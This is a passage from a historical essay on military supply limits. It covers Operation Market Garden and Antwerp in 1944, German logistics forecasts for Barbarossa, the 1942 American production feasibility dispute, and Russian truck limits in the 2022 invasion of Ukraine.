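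Aircraft assigned to carry paratroopers were unavailable to carry petrol. Omar Bradley, who commanded the main American army group, complained that an earlier airborne plan, for the Belgian city of Tournai, deprived him of an average of 823 tons of air supply a day for six days. His own troops then captured Tournai before the drop could take place. American planners allowed 650 tons a day for a division and its supporting troops, so the lost flights would have supplied little more than one division. MacDonald doubts that the American armies halted in mid-September because supply aircraft were diverted to Market Garden. He points to worn-out equipment, tired troops, rough country and a recovering enemy.

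### Twenty thousand vehicles on one road

XXX Corps had about 64 miles (103 km) to cover from the Belgian border to Arnhem. MacDonald's figure of about 80 miles for the corridor looks too long, since the Allies gained about 60 miles and ended just across the river from the town. The corps had some 20,000 vehicles, and much of the road ran through wet, low-lying country where tanks could not easily leave it.

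As a rough estimate, 20,000 vehicles in single file, with 50 metres per vehicle, would stretch for 1,000 km, almost ten times the length of the road. At 15 km/h, 300 vehicles would pass a given point each hour, and the whole corps would take 67 hours to go by. The leading tanks could reach Arnhem in seven hours if unopposed, but the last vehicles would arrive nearly three days after them. Driving two abreast would halve the time but leave no room for ambulances or empty trucks coming back.

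The leading units fell behind as follows.

| Place | Planned arrival | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Eindhoven | 17 September | Reached on the evening of the 18th |
| Nijmegen | 18 September | Reached on the 19th; road bridge taken on the evening of the 20th |
| Arnhem | 19 or 20 September | Never reached; first troops got to the river nearby on the 22nd |

Traffic caused little of the first delay. German guns beside the road slowed the tanks on the first afternoon, and at Son, north of Eindhoven, the Germans blew up the canal bridge as the Americans approached. British engineers built a replacement overnight, and the tanks crossed early on 19 September and reached Nijmegen later that day, about a day behind schedule. German troops held the Nijmegen bridge for another day and a half, until American infantry crossed the Waal in small boats and attacked it from the far side.

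The congestion did more harm after that. The tanks at Nijmegen needed infantry to clear the country between the two rivers, because the tanks had to cross it on raised roads in full view of German guns. The infantry division that was supposed to follow them was strung out to the south. German attacks also closed the road near Veghel on 22 September for about a day, and again a little farther south on the 24th.

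The road could have carried the supplies. Three divisions of XXX Corps and three airborne divisions would have needed 3,900 tons a day at the American rate of 650 tons each, well below the 8,400 short tons that the US Army manual allows for a concrete road. But the same road also had to carry the fighting troops and their bridging equipment, and there was no other good road when the Germans cut it.

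Two more British corps were supposed to advance on either side and widen the corridor, but they made slow progress. Here the general supply shortage did affect the operation. MacDonald reports that a British corps had spent about two weeks west of the Seine while its vehicles supplied the rest of the Second Army. That was VIII Corps, which then had to protect the right side of the road.

### What the Germans had near Arnhem

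Many historians blame the failure on poor intelligence and poor choices. Allied estimates of German strength were certainly far too low. A week before the landings, the intelligence chief at Eisenhower's headquarters believed the Germans had the equivalent of 11 infantry and 4 armoured divisions to hold the entire West Wall, and declared that this was not enough. Four days before the landings, British airborne headquarters expected at most 50 to 100 German tanks in and around the Netherlands.

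Two SS armoured divisions were refitting near Arnhem. Both were far below strength after Normandy, but they could still stop lightly armed paratroopers. MacDonald writes that the only warning came too late to affect Eisenhower's decision. According to Fox, decoded German radio messages, known as Ultra, showed reinforcements around Arnhem, and Miles Dempsey, who commanded the British Second Army, visited Montgomery to raise this evidence and reports from the Dutch resistance. MacDonald wrote before Ultra became public in 1974, which may explain the difference. Both accounts could be right, since a warning too late for Eisenhower on 10 September could still have led Montgomery to change the plan before the 17th.

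Landing far from the bridge was also a choice, made by air commanders who wanted to avoid anti-aircraft fire. The same number of aircraft could have landed some of the troops closer. At Nijmegen, the Americans gave priority to high ground south-east of the town and made only a weak attempt on the town's bridge on the first day. *Browning's briefing* blames airlift for the loss of surprise, but a stronger early move at Nijmegen would have needed no more aircraft. *Learning the Hard Way*, an article in Air Power Review, argues that the Allies had neglected vital lessons about airborne operations from Sicily and Normandy.

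These explanations conflict with the transport explanation less than they seem to. The air fleet needed three days to deliver an army, and the road stretched a corps into a long, thin column. That might have been adequate against the enemy that Allied intelligence described, but it wasn't against the Germans who were actually there. A calculation made before the operation also had to account for the enemy, because the planners knew how many aircraft they had, but how much harm a delay would do depended on the Germans.

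Supply problems may have done the most harm before the operation began. The British advanced about 300 miles between 26 August and 3 September, and Montgomery then halted XXX Corps at Brussels. Weapons and Warfare quotes him as saying that his transport could work 150 miles from its ports and was now more than 300 miles from Bayeux, in Normandy, and that he was bringing only 6,000 tons a day into France, half of what his armies consumed. Horrocks later claimed that he had enough fuel to carry on. If he was right, the halt was unnecessary, and it gave the Germans several days to organise a defence along the Dutch canals when there was very little to stop a British advance.

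### Why Antwerp had to wait

The British had captured Antwerp, one of the largest ports in Europe, on 4 September with its docks almost intact. Ships could not reach it because the city lies about sixty miles up the Scheldt estuary and the Germans held the banks. Eisenhower could have ordered Montgomery to clear them first. Instead, he approved Market Garden, which committed the Second Army elsewhere and left the job to the First Canadian Army, which was still besieging ports on the Channel coast.

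Figures in *The Tyranny of Logistics* (Ruppenthal, 1959), part of the US Army's official history of the war, show that the binding constraint in September was the haul from the coast. American ships were unloading just under 35,000 tons a day, mostly at Cherbourg and over the Normandy beaches, and more than a hundred cargo ships were waiting offshore. Yet only 8,000 to 10,000 tons a day reached the forward areas, because the supply lines were 450 miles long and the army had taken trucks away from the ports to run them, leaving as few as sixteen truck companies to clear cargo from the quays. Antwerp is less than 100 miles from Aachen, where the American First Army had reached the German border, so using its port would have cut most of that haul as well as added space for ships.

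MacDonald defends the decision to put off clearing the Scheldt. He argues that on 10 September the port situation was alarming but not yet critical. Eisenhower still hoped to use ports in Brittany, the beaches were working well, and Le Havre would soon open. A success in Holland would also have cut off the Germans in the west of the country, including those blocking Antwerp, making the Scheldt easier to clear. Some senior officers remembered how quickly Germany had collapsed in 1918 and thought the war might end before anyone needed another port.

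This defence reasonably describes what Eisenhower could have known, although his own words weaken it. By 13 September he was writing that a week or ten days of bad weather in the Channel would paralyse the armies. Market Garden also used up the little spare transport the Allies had. The Americans immobilised three newly arrived divisions in Normandy so that their vehicles could carry 500 tons a day to the British, which left almost nothing for an attack on the Scheldt.

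The Canadians did not begin their main offensive on the estuary until October. They suffered more than 6,000 casualties and did not finish clearing it until 8 November. The navy then had to sweep the mines, and the first supply convoy docked on 28 November. Fox cites Montgomery's later admission that failing to clear the estuary was a fatal flaw. An earlier start would probably have opened the port some weeks sooner, but nobody can say how many, because the Germans would have fought for the estuary in September too.

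### Could one thrust have ended the war?

The Antwerp decision was part of a larger dispute, which historians call single thrust versus broad front. Eisenhower wanted his armies to advance side by side to the Rhine and halt there to build up supplies before the final offensive. Montgomery wanted to stop most of the front and concentrate everything on one attack in the north. In August he proposed a force of about forty divisions, which Armchair General quotes him as promising would be so strong that it "need fear nothing". George Patton, whose American Third Army was farther south, wanted the same priority for himself.

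The Allies could not have supplied the forty divisions Montgomery wanted for his thrust. At 650 tons each, they would have needed 26,000 tons a day. In September the Americans delivered at most 10,000 tons a day to the forward areas, and Montgomery was bringing 6,000 tons a day into France. That makes 16,000 tons at most, even if all the British supplies had reached the front. Eisenhower's staff used a lower standard of 560 tons a day for a division, but at that rate the thrust would still have been more than 6,000 tons short. Halting Patton, as Montgomery demanded, would have made little difference, because Patton's Third Army was receiving only 2,500 tons a day. That was about half of what it needed and enough for fewer than four divisions at 650 tons each.

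Smaller thrusts were easier to supply. Eisenhower's staff considered sending Patton across the Rhine with ten or twelve divisions and thought he could perhaps reach Frankfurt if the other armies stood still and bombers carried supplies. They rejected the idea because Frankfurt was not worth the risk and delay. The advance would have had an exposed northern flank about 300 miles long, would have postponed Antwerp indefinitely, and could have won the war only if the shock made Germany surrender.

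In early September the staff also calculated what Montgomery would need for a thrust to Berlin. The plan used five corps, three of them heading for Berlin and the others for Bremen and Hamburg and for the Frankfurt and Magdeburg area. The transport worked out like this:

- **Needed:** the equivalent of 489 truck companies.
- **Available:** 347, a shortage of 142.
- **From other divisions:** 181 more, taken from American and British units that would stay behind.
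- **From the air:** 2,000 tons a day, equivalent to 60 more.

On paper, that left 99 companies to spare. The plan required ten American divisions to give up their transport and another twelve to stay inactive, and only three American divisions would have reached Berlin, on reduced supplies. The staff concluded that the operation was possible, but they had assumed that by 15 September both army groups would be on the Rhine and Antwerp would be unloading 1,500 tons a day. Neither happened, so *The Tyranny of Logistics* judges the operation "quite infeasible".

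The staff's figures also show how quickly a truck company's daily deliveries fell with distance. In the Berlin study, 2,000 tons of air supply a day replaced 60 truck companies, or 33 tons per company. Later in September, planners considering a shorter advance beyond the Ruhr assumed the same tonnage would replace about 30 companies, or 67 tons per company. The truck table in the first section shows the same effect.

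Supporters of a single thrust can reply that these planners had already been wrong, since the armies reached the German border in September and the invasion plan had not expected them there until the following May. In *War of the accountants*, his chapter on 1944, Van Creveld likewise sees no very clear connection between the amount of preparation and success in the campaigns he covers earlier in his book. But the supply services had supplied the pursuit by immobilising divisions, borrowing trucks from the ports and putting off repairs. By mid-September they had already used these remedies, and the trucks and tanks were wearing out.

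Ruppenthal's *Logistics and the Broad-Front Strategy* therefore treats Eisenhower's choice as largely a decision about supply. Roh's *Operational Pause vs. Offensive Culmination* (1988) defends that choice on different grounds. Roh, an American army officer, uses the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of a culminating point, after which an attacker is no longer clearly stronger than the defender and risks losing what he has gained. A government that wants a favourable peace can stop there and negotiate. The Allies wanted unconditional surrender, so Eisenhower needed enough strength left to destroy the German army, and in Roh's view he had to stop and rebuild first. The invasion plan had included a pause of at least a month at the Seine, but the Allies skipped it and Eisenhower paused at the German border instead.

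The tonnage figures are strong evidence that the Allies could not have supplied an advance on Berlin or any attack with forty divisions. They do not rule out a smaller attack on the Ruhr, especially one that began in late August. The supply officers thought the Ruhr was at the very limit of their reach, and whether a smaller force could have taken and held it depended on German resistance as well as tonnage.

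### If the bridge at Arnhem had held

Even if XXX Corps had crossed the Lower Rhine on 20 September, Eisenhower had never meant Market Garden to lead straight on to Berlin. On 22 September, with the battle still going on, he told his commanders to distinguish between the supplies needed for their present objectives, which included the Ruhr, and those needed for the final drive. He insisted on having another deep-water port before the final drive could begin.

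Two days later, his planners listed the conditions for even a limited advance beyond the Ruhr in October: no more than 25 divisions forward on the Rhine, reserves at half the usual level, slight German opposition and success within about two weeks. They did not expect all of these conditions to be met, and supplies were shorter than they had hoped. In October Bradley's army group had up to 23 divisions in the line, but *The Tyranny of Logistics* reports that it received enough supplies to support only 13 properly.

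A victory at Arnhem would therefore have led to an operational pause of about two months, until the first convoy reached Antwerp. The Allies would still have benefited from being across the Rhine, which they did not actually cross until March 1945. But the British would have had to hold the bridgehead throughout the pause, at the end of the same road, while the Germans brought up reinforcements by rail from the Ruhr.

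## Has such an analysis been right before the event?

Most of the calculations in the last two sections come from historians who knew how the campaigns ended. Anyone who knows that an army stopped can usually find a shortage to explain it. A forecast is a fairer test of the method, especially if it gives a distance, date or quantity that can be checked against what happened.

German staff officers made forecasts of this kind before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. American economists made one in 1942 about their own country's arms programme, and an American army officer made one about the Russian army three months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. All of them identified real limits, but only the economists got the plan changed.

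### What the German planners expected in 1941

The invasion, Operation Barbarossa, involved 3 million German soldiers, half a million troops from Germany's allies, 600,000 vehicles and 625,000 horses. Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe* places their objectives 1,000 to 1,500 km from the start lines. General Erich Marcks drafted an early plan for the German army in the summer of 1940, and the U.S. Army's *German Campaign in Russia* gives his timetable.

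| Phase | Distance | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Drive the Soviet forces back from the border | Up to 250 miles | 3 weeks |
| Cross the belt of forests and rivers | 60–120 miles | 2–4 weeks |
| Take Moscow and Leningrad and enter eastern Ukraine | 200–250 miles | 1–2 weeks if the Red Army was beaten, otherwise 3–6 weeks |
| Pursue to the Don, the Volga and the northern Dvina | 250–500 miles | 2–4 weeks |

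The extra weeks in the third phase were for bringing up supplies, so Marcks expected an operational pause about 310 to 370 miles (500 to 600 km) beyond the border if the Red Army was still fighting. He estimated the whole campaign would take 9 to 17 weeks.

Soviet rails were about 9 cm farther apart than German ones, so engineers would have to convert every line beyond the old Polish border. General Franz Halder, chief of the army's General Staff, told Hitler in February 1941 that trucks would have to carry most of the supplies at first. He planned special long-distance truck units and wanted to share transport with the air force so that no vehicle stood idle. But *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War* (Davie, 2017) puts the maximum range at which motor vehicles could support operations there at 300 to 400 km, well short of the point where Marcks expected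 to pause.

General Eduard Wagner, who ran the army's supply division, prepared a supply plan to go with the operational one. General Friedrich Paulus, Halder's deputy for operations, tested the operational plan in a war game that began on 29 November 1940 and continued on 3 and 7 December. Before each new stage, he told the players how far they had advanced, what condition the troops were in and what supplies they had. The last stage covered the advance beyond a line from Kiev through Minsk to Lake Peipus. It showed that if the Red Army kept fighting, the German army would hardly be strong enough to spread out across a country that widened like a funnel.

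By then Hitler had agreed to the plan, which Halder had presented to him on 5 December. Senior staff officers met on 13 and 14 December and concluded that the campaign would last no more than eight to ten weeks, and Hitler signed the directive on 18 December. Wagner had scheduled his supply exercises for December and January, and the army held more in March. Much of this work tested how to supply a plan the army had already adopted.

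Halder had also narrowed the question. He asked the chiefs of staff of the three army groups to study the campaign independently, but only as far as the defeat of the Soviet forces in Belarus and western Ukraine, which left out the area where supply would be hardest.

German officers had thought little of the Red Army since its poor performance against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, so they planned on the shorter of Marcks's two timetables. That timetable depended on the Red Army standing and fighting west of the Dnieper and Dvina rivers. When an army group commander asked Halder whether he had any facts to support this assumption, Halder replied, "It might easily turn out different." Georg Thomas, the head of the armed forces' economic office, warned that Germany would gain from a longer war only if it solved the transport problem. Hitler saw the value of the study but did not fundamentally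 change his plans.

### How far the railways reached

Each German army group had one railway line to supply its advance. Trucks had to carry the rest, and they were of about 2,000 different types, many of them taken from occupied countries. Van Creveld, quoted in Weapons and Warfare, estimates that supplying an advance to Moscow by road would have required at least ten times as many vehicles as the Germans had.

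Converting the track was the easier part of the railway problem. German engineers converted 6,000 km of Russian-gauge line within months in 1915, and in 1941 their converted track reached Smolensk before the end of July. But a steam locomotive worked only the 80 km or so between its own depot and the next, so the traffic on a line depended on how many locomotives each depot had. According to Davie, the railway directorate for the central sector started work in Brest with 60 men and no telephones, route maps or timetables. It had to send locomotives out for days at a time to find out what was there.

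Some of this was avoidable. When army planners asked the German state railway for information in 1940, it had none because nobody had told it that the Soviet Union was a target. Yet German firms had built locomotives for the Soviet railways in the 1920s, and in 1938 a Soviet magazine had published an entire German-language issue on the network.

As in 1914, the Germans had prepared the railways well on their own side of the border. With 30,000 workers and 300,000 tonnes of steel, they raised the capacity of the lines across the Vistula from 198 pairs of trains a day to 468. Far fewer trains got through on the other side. The CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point* collects the train counts from Halder's diary. Towards the end of July only 30 or 40 supply trains a day were reaching the whole front, and by 11 September the average was 59. In the first half of August the armies used 340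 trainloads of ammunition, about 23 a day, and in late September they needed 30 trains of fuel a day. Together that makes 53 trains a day before counting food, fodder or spare parts, though the comparison is rough because the dates differ.

The advance on Moscow halted around Smolensk from the end of July to the end of August. Smolensk is about 390 miles in a straight line from the border at Brest, slightly farther than Marcks's figure for the pause. A Weapons and Warfare article on the campaign blames the halt on a shortage of transport for fuel and ammunition and on the Soviet Union's mobilisation of new forces. It rejects the usual explanation, that Hitler and his generals were arguing over whether to attack Moscow next or Leningrad and Kiev. David Stahel also dates the invasion's failure to the summer, months before the German retreat from Moscow.

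The historian Russel Stolfi disagreed. *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)*, an online forum discussion, quotes a passage giving his view that the railway to Smolensk could have supported an attack on Moscow before the middle of August. Halder's diary gives this view some support, since he noted on 7 August that heavy trucks could cover the 400 km from the railheads to Moscow, Leningrad or Poltava. But 400 km was the farthest that trucks could usefully carry supplies, and the trucks were wearing out. The army had lost 22% of its cars and trucks by 11 September and 30% by 18 November, when another 55% needed repair.

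Stolfi may be right that one army group could have reached Moscow in August if the others had waited, but that would not have settled the war by itself. Ernst Köstring, the German military attaché in Moscow, had told Marcks that taking the city would not be decisive, because the Soviet Union had vast industrial resources beyond the Urals.

The German forecasts were therefore more accurate than the German plan. Marcks was nearly right about where the army would have to pause, and Paulus's game correctly showed that it would be too weak to go much farther against continued resistance. Supply problems and the panzer divisions' heavy casualties in July both helped stop the Germans. The estimate of eight to ten weeks was wrong mainly because it assumed a beaten enemy, against whom supply would have been a much smaller problem.

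### An American estimate with the wrong tonnages

During the winter of 1941–42, American intelligence analysts tried to work out whether supply problems had held the Germans back and what the Germans could do in the spring. They had almost no official data, so they reconstructed the campaign division by division from the *New York Times*. They sorted the fighting into seven types, from sieges to major offensives, and estimated how much each kind of division would consume per day in each type of fighting. They compared the total with what the captured railways could carry.

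Many of their numbers were badly wrong. They put ammunition use for part of August at about 66,000 tons a day, when Halder's figures imply about 8,200. They put rail traffic to the main bases at 275 supply trains a day, more than four times the real number. One large error was assuming that the Germans replaced lost men and equipment as they went, although the armies had fallen to about half their original combat strength.

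The estimates of demand and capacity were both too high by similar amounts, so the errors largely cancelled out. The analysts concluded that the Germans had suffered only temporary and local shortages during the campaign, and had used the quiet periods at the front to build up supplies. The CIA article accepts this conclusion. The conclusion is consistent with the halt at Smolensk, because an army that stops attacking uses fewer supplies and can manage with a transport capacity too small to support its advance.

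The analysts also forecast that the weather would allow new offensives from 15 April at Kharkov, 24 April at Moscow and 9 May at Leningrad. They added that winter railway trouble might delay or weaken the attacks in the centre and north. The Germans launched no major offensive in either of those sectors in 1942, and their attack around Kharkov began on 17 May. This was a modest success, since the analysts had only hinted at the delay. It also depended on luck, because if they had overestimated only the railways, they would have found no supply problem.

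### The feasibility dispute of 1942

In January 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt told Congress that American factories should build 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks that year, and 125,000 aircraft and 75,000 tanks in 1943. The army, the navy and the programme of aid to allies added their own requirements, and nobody had checked whether the economy could produce the total.

The job fell to the War Production Board, the agency that ran American war industry under Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive. Robert Nathan, a 33-year-old economist, chaired its Planning Committee. He had been an "all-out expansionist", according to Time's *Nelson's Brain Boys*, and had helped to get an earlier, very large arms programme adopted, so the army could hardly dismiss him as timid. The committee's published minutes list Simon Kuznets as head of its Program Analysis and Research Section. Kuznets had produced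 the first official estimates of American national income in the 1930s and later won the Nobel prize in economics.

Their method, as *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) describes it, was an analysis of gross national product and the labour force. Gross national product is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The basic comparison is simple:

room for war production = national product − essential civilian consumption − other necessary spending

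An analyst estimates next year's national product from the number of workers, their hours and their output per hour. He subtracts what civilians and the rest of the economy cannot do without, then compares the remainder with the cost of everything the armed services have ordered. The army and the factories draw on the same labour force, so each man who joins the army leaves one fewer to work in a factory. This is a logistics feasibility analysis with the economy in place of the truck fleet. It helps that, unlike in the military version, none of the quantities depends on how hard an enemy fights.

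The services wanted about $93 billion of war production and construction in 1943, and the planners thought the economy could manage about $75 billion. The programme was therefore about a quarter too big. The shortfall would be uneven, because with too many orders competing for the same steel and machine tools, some factories would finish their part of a weapon and others would not. HistoryNet gives aircraft without spark plugs and warships without watertight hatches as examples of the danger.

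The planners sent their report to the military in September. Brehon Somervell, the general in charge of army supply, was furious and wrote that it should be "carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". He thought the estimates were too uncertain to justify lower production goals. Another argument against lowering them was that factories would produce more if the goals stayed out of reach. Somervell also scorned the planners' proposal for a new council to decide strategy and production together.

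His doubts about the numbers had some basis. *Industrial Mobilization*, a chapter on the American war economy, reports that the United States still had 5 million unemployed at the end of 1941. An economy with that many idle workers can grow very quickly, and nobody knew exactly how far. According to the chapter, output could have been even higher if the government had not taken until May 1943 to complete its system for managing the effort. The limit on output depended partly on organisation, so it was less firm than a limit set by the number of trucks in a fleet.

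After about two weeks of argument the two sides compromised. The military conceded that its goals "ought not be far in front of estimated maximum production", and in November the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut the 1943 programme by about 14%, to about $80 billion. Nelson agreed to a Controlled Materials Plan. Under it, the board divided the available steel, copper and aluminium among the services and other claimants, and each divided its share among its own contractors. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* links the decision that followed the dispute to the eventual size of the armed forces, because the same people could not both serve and work in industry.

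The government dropped the original programme, so nobody can say how it would have turned out. The closest thing to a test is output in 1942, when factories built about 48,000 aircraft and 25,000 tanks, well below Roosevelt's goals of 60,000 and 45,000. The aircraft shortfall is better evidence, because the tank shortfall was partly due to a decision to favour other weapons. The aircraft shortfall suggests that the planners were right that the programme was too large, but it cannot show whether the true limit for 1943 was $75 billion or somewhat more.

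### A 90-mile limit for the Russian army

Vershinin's *Feeding the Bear*, whose truck arithmetic the first section used, came out in November 2021, while Russian forces were gathering near Ukraine. It applied that arithmetic to a scenario that worried NATO, in which Russia would seize the Baltic states before the alliance could respond and then dare it to fight for them.

War games at RAND, an American research organisation, had suggested that Russia could do this within three days. Vershinin agreed that Russia had the combat power but objected that the games' timetable left no time for resupply. In an operation of 36 to 72 hours, the Russian army would have to refuel at least once. Its field pipelines took three to four days to lay, so all the fuel would have to come by truck.

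Vershinin then looked at the number of trucks. On paper, each Russian field army had one supply brigade with 150 general cargo trucks and 260 specialised ones. Each army also had 56 to 90 rocket launchers, and reloading one launcher took a full truck. Reloading after a single volley would therefore use 37% to 60% of the cargo trucks, leaving only the rest to carry shells and food. He concluded that the army could not meet its needs more than 90 miles (145 km) from its supply dumps, and that reaching 180 miles would take twice as many trucks.

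The Baltic railways use the Russian gauge, but Russia would need several days to capture and open railheads, and NATO could destroy a few key bridges with missiles. In War on the Rocks, Vershinin estimated that the Russian advance there would pause for two to three days, which would let NATO's rapid-reaction force arrive. In Poland, the pause could last up to two weeks, because the wide-gauge lines from Belarus stop at the border and the nearest Russian railheads would be 130 and 177 miles from Warsaw. He advised NATO to avoid a decisive battle at the border, where the Russians would be close to their depots, and instead draw them in and attack their trucks, bridges and pipelines.

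His formal forecast was that Russia would struggle to advance more than 90 miles beyond the borders of the former Soviet Union without a pause. Ukraine lies inside those borders and has Russian-gauge railways, so the 2022 invasion tested the truck limit behind the forecast but not the forecast itself. On Ukraine, he wrote only that analysts should watch the build-up of supply units and dumps to judge how far the Russian army planned to go.

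### What stopped the columns in 2022

Russian forces invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and advanced up to 120 miles in two days. They then stopped for several days after using up the fuel and supplies they carried. This fits Vershinin's calculation quite well, since Russia's battalion groups carried enough supplies for about three days and could outrun their trucks until those supplies ran out.

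But the advance stopped for several reasons, which are easier to separate by comparing the main directions of attack. *Russian Military Logistics in the Ukraine War* (Schwartz, Fink and colleagues, 2023), a study for the American research organisation CNA, gives the distances to Kyiv and Kherson.

| Direction | Distance | Railways | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharkiv | About 20 miles from the border | Close to Russian railheads | Failed at once against strong resistance |
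| Kyiv | About 90 miles | Ukrainians held cities on the lines | Stalled; the Russians had left by early April |
| Kherson | About 120 miles | Russians captured them | Took the city |

In this table, the longest advance did best and the shortest did worst, the opposite of what a simple rule that supply fails after 90 miles would predict. The attack on Kharkiv failed in combat, and its supply line was not long. In the south, the Russians captured railways early, so their trucks had less far to go. They also faced weaker defences there and had probably infiltrated Ukraine's security services, so the railways explain only part of their success.

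The Kyiv advance is the best evidence for Vershinin's method, although the effects of supply problems and Ukrainian resistance are hard to separate. Ukrainian troops held out in Chernihiv, Nizhyn and Sumy, which denied the Russians the railways through those cities. The Russians bypassed the cities and relied on trucks, which the defenders ambushed. An analysis cited by Schwartz and colleagues found that Russian troops east of Kyiv could not get more than 90 to 100 km from their supply depots, about two thirds of Vershinin's figure. Two tank regiments in the north-east abandoned more than 40 tanks for lack of fuel.

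The Bulwark's *Russia's Logistical Nightmare Will Keep Getting Worse* reported in March 2022 that only the thrust from Sumy towards Kyiv had gone much beyond 140 km. That conflicts with the figure of 120 miles (about 190 km) for the advance to Kherson. The difference probably depends on whether the distance is measured from the border or from the depots.

Poor planning made all of this worse. Most units received their orders only 24 hours before the invasion, and many set out short of fuel, food, ammunition and maps. The plan sent them along six or more routes at once, so units on different routes competed for the same trucks. Russia used more than 100 battalion groups. The United States had invaded Iraq in 2003 with a force of similar size but only 50 comparable units, because far more of its soldiers worked in supply. Russian columns expected little opposition and drove close together down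 a few roads, and one traffic jam near Kyiv grew to about 40 miles. Schwartz and colleagues attribute much of the supply failure to the scale and complexity of the plan, but also find that the army had too few trucks.

Later events support the importance of trucks. Russia's supplies improved once it left Kyiv and concentrated on the Donbas, which has a dense railway network close to Russia. In the first 19 days of April, it delivered more than 13,600 tonnes of fuel by rail to a single station in the Luhansk region. In the first weeks of the war, the army had generally still had fuel and shells but had been unable to move them the last part of the way.

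Vershinin's second forecast was less accurate. In March 2022 he wrote that supply problems would slow the invasion but were unlikely to stop it. In his Modern War Institute article he expected Russia to open new railheads and then advance another 90 to 120 miles, with drives on Odesa and Dnipro and a battle for Kyiv after the railway cities had fallen. Within a month the Russians had withdrawn from Kyiv, and in the autumn the Ukrainians retook Kherson. His reasoning about railheads was sound, but he could not infer from it whether the Ukrainians would give up the cities.

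Another forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. In a later report that cites Vershinin, RAND judged that Russia lacked the capacity for a long war under sanctions and could not make enough equipment to keep its army in the field. Russia was still attacking in 2025. The number of trucks is fixed when calculating what they can carry this week, but over several years a government can build factories, buy abroad and requisition civilian vehicles.

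### Why the economists got the plan changed

The warning that worked came from Nathan and Kuznets, who worked for a civilian agency with influence over the steel that the army needed, so Somervell could insult their report but had to negotiate with Nelson. Wagner and Paulus worked for Halder, whose staff had written the plan. The quality of the analysis does not explain the different outcomes, since Kuznets's estimates were uncertain and Marcks had forecast the German pause to within about 80 miles.

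The American programme was also much easier to cut without giving up its purpose. The United States could fight the war with $80 billion of production in 1943, and if the planners had been too cautious, it could have raised the target again. Adding a supply pause to the German plan would have been harder. Marcks had assumed a start in May, but the invasion began on 22 June, so his longest timetable, 17 weeks, would have ended on 19 October, just before German planners expected mud to block the roads. A staff officer who took the pause seriously would have had to argue for postponing or abandoning the invasion, and Hitler had already decided to attack.

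Russia's planners had prepared for only a few weeks of major fighting, and they gave most commanders no time to object. Vershinin was writing for NATO and had no way to influence them. His advice to watch the supply dumps could also have misled his readers about Ukraine, because small dumps might have suggested that Russia was bluffing when in fact its leaders expected a short war.

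## When have campaigns done what the calculation ruled out?

Supply forecasts can also be far too cautious. The best-documented example is the Allied pursuit across France in August and September 1944. Before the invasion, Allied planners thought they could not support twelve American divisions in an attack beyond the Seine until early October. By 4 September the supply services were supporting sixteen divisions 150 miles beyond the river.

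### Eight months ahead of the plan

The planners had drawn phase lines across the map of France, each showing where the armies should be a certain number of days after the landings on 6 June. They assumed that the Germans would make a stand at each major river and that the Allies would advance at a fairly steady pace. The army used this forecast to decide how many trucks and supply troops to send. The dates below come from *The Tyranny of Logistics*.

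| Line | Planned date | Actual date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase line in Normandy | 26 June | 25 July | 29 days late |
| The Seine | 4 September | 24 August | 11 days early |
| Paris | 19 October | 25 August | 55 days early |
| German border near Aachen | 2 May 1945 | Mid-September | About 230 days early |

Ruppenthal gives an even larger gap for the front as a whole. On 12 September the armies were on a line that the planners had expected them to reach on 22 May 1945, and they had covered the last 260 days of the schedule in 19 days. Germany surrendered on 8 May, six days after the planners had expected the armies to be at Aachen.

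The slow start helped because the armies spent seven weeks close to the beaches, where they were easy to supply, and engineers had time to repair the port of Cherbourg. New divisions kept arriving on schedule, so the Allies broke out with a large force and some reserves of supplies. The armies had used up those reserves by the time they reached the Seine, but Eisenhower skipped the month-long pause planned there because the German army in front of them had collapsed.

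In early June the planners reported that the supply plan had no margin of safety even at the expected pace, and that a faster advance would leave the armies short of port capacity and transport. Colley, in an article for HistoryNet, writes that the army authorised only 160 truck companies for the campaign, although its transport planners thought it needed 240. The planners were right that a fast advance would overload the trucks, but they underestimated how far the armies could still go.

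### Where the transport came from

The Communications Zone, which supplied the American armies in France, found most of the extra transport by taking it from other uses. It immobilised three divisions, took trucks from the ports, and borrowed cargo trucks from artillery and anti-aircraft units. The armies also sent their own trucks far to the rear to collect supplies. Some units acted irregularly, hijacking supplies or diverting whole truck companies.

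The armies also got by on less than they required. In mid-September the American First Army was receiving about 3,300 tons a day, and both it and Patton's Third Army were getting only about half of what they needed. An army chasing a beaten enemy fires few shells, so it can move for a while on deliveries that would not sustain a battle. It can also put off replacing worn equipment, as both armies did.

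The best-known stopgap was the Red Ball Express, truck convoys running on roads the army reserved for them. It began on 25 August with orders to move 75,000 tons to depots around Chartres, south-west of Paris, and had done so by 5 September. Colley puts its peak at 29 August, when 132 companies with 5,958 vehicles carried 12,342 tons. The army then extended the route towards the front and kept the convoys running until 16 November. *Transportation Developments*, another chapter of the army's official history, gives a total of 412,193 tons in 81 days. That averages 5,088 tons a day, enough for about eight divisions at 650 tons each.

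The truck formula that counts only whole trips per day gave a limit of 225 miles on Vershinin's assumptions, so it would have ruled out the Red Ball runs. In the last week of September, the average Red Ball round trip was 714 miles, or about 357 miles each way, and took 71 hours, an average of 10 mph including stops and loading. The army let a trip take three days. It sent out 1,542 trucks a day with 5.3 tons each, so roughly 4,600 of its 5,400 trucks were on the road at any one time.

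Distance still greatly reduced what each truck could deliver. Those 5,400 trucks delivered 8,209 tons a day, or 1.5 tons per truck. A 5-ton truck making three trips a day to a point 45 miles away delivers ten times as much. But no distance reduced deliveries to zero, so the commanders could keep extending the haul as long as they could find more trucks and accept less from each.

The Red Ball Express contributed less to the pursuit than its fame suggests. At its September average of about 6,900 tons a day, it would have carried about 140,000 tons by the middle of the month, when the armies halted. It therefore carried about two thirds of its total later, while the armies were trying to recover.

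The Red Lion route, a smaller service that carried supplies from Bayeux to Brussels for Market Garden, did better per truck. It averaged 650 tons a day against a target of 500. Its trucks loaded at one dump and unloaded at another, so they wasted little time collecting cargo. Almost half of the 18,000 tons it carried went to the two American airborne divisions, although American critics complained at the time that the trucks were serving the British.

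### The price of the pursuit

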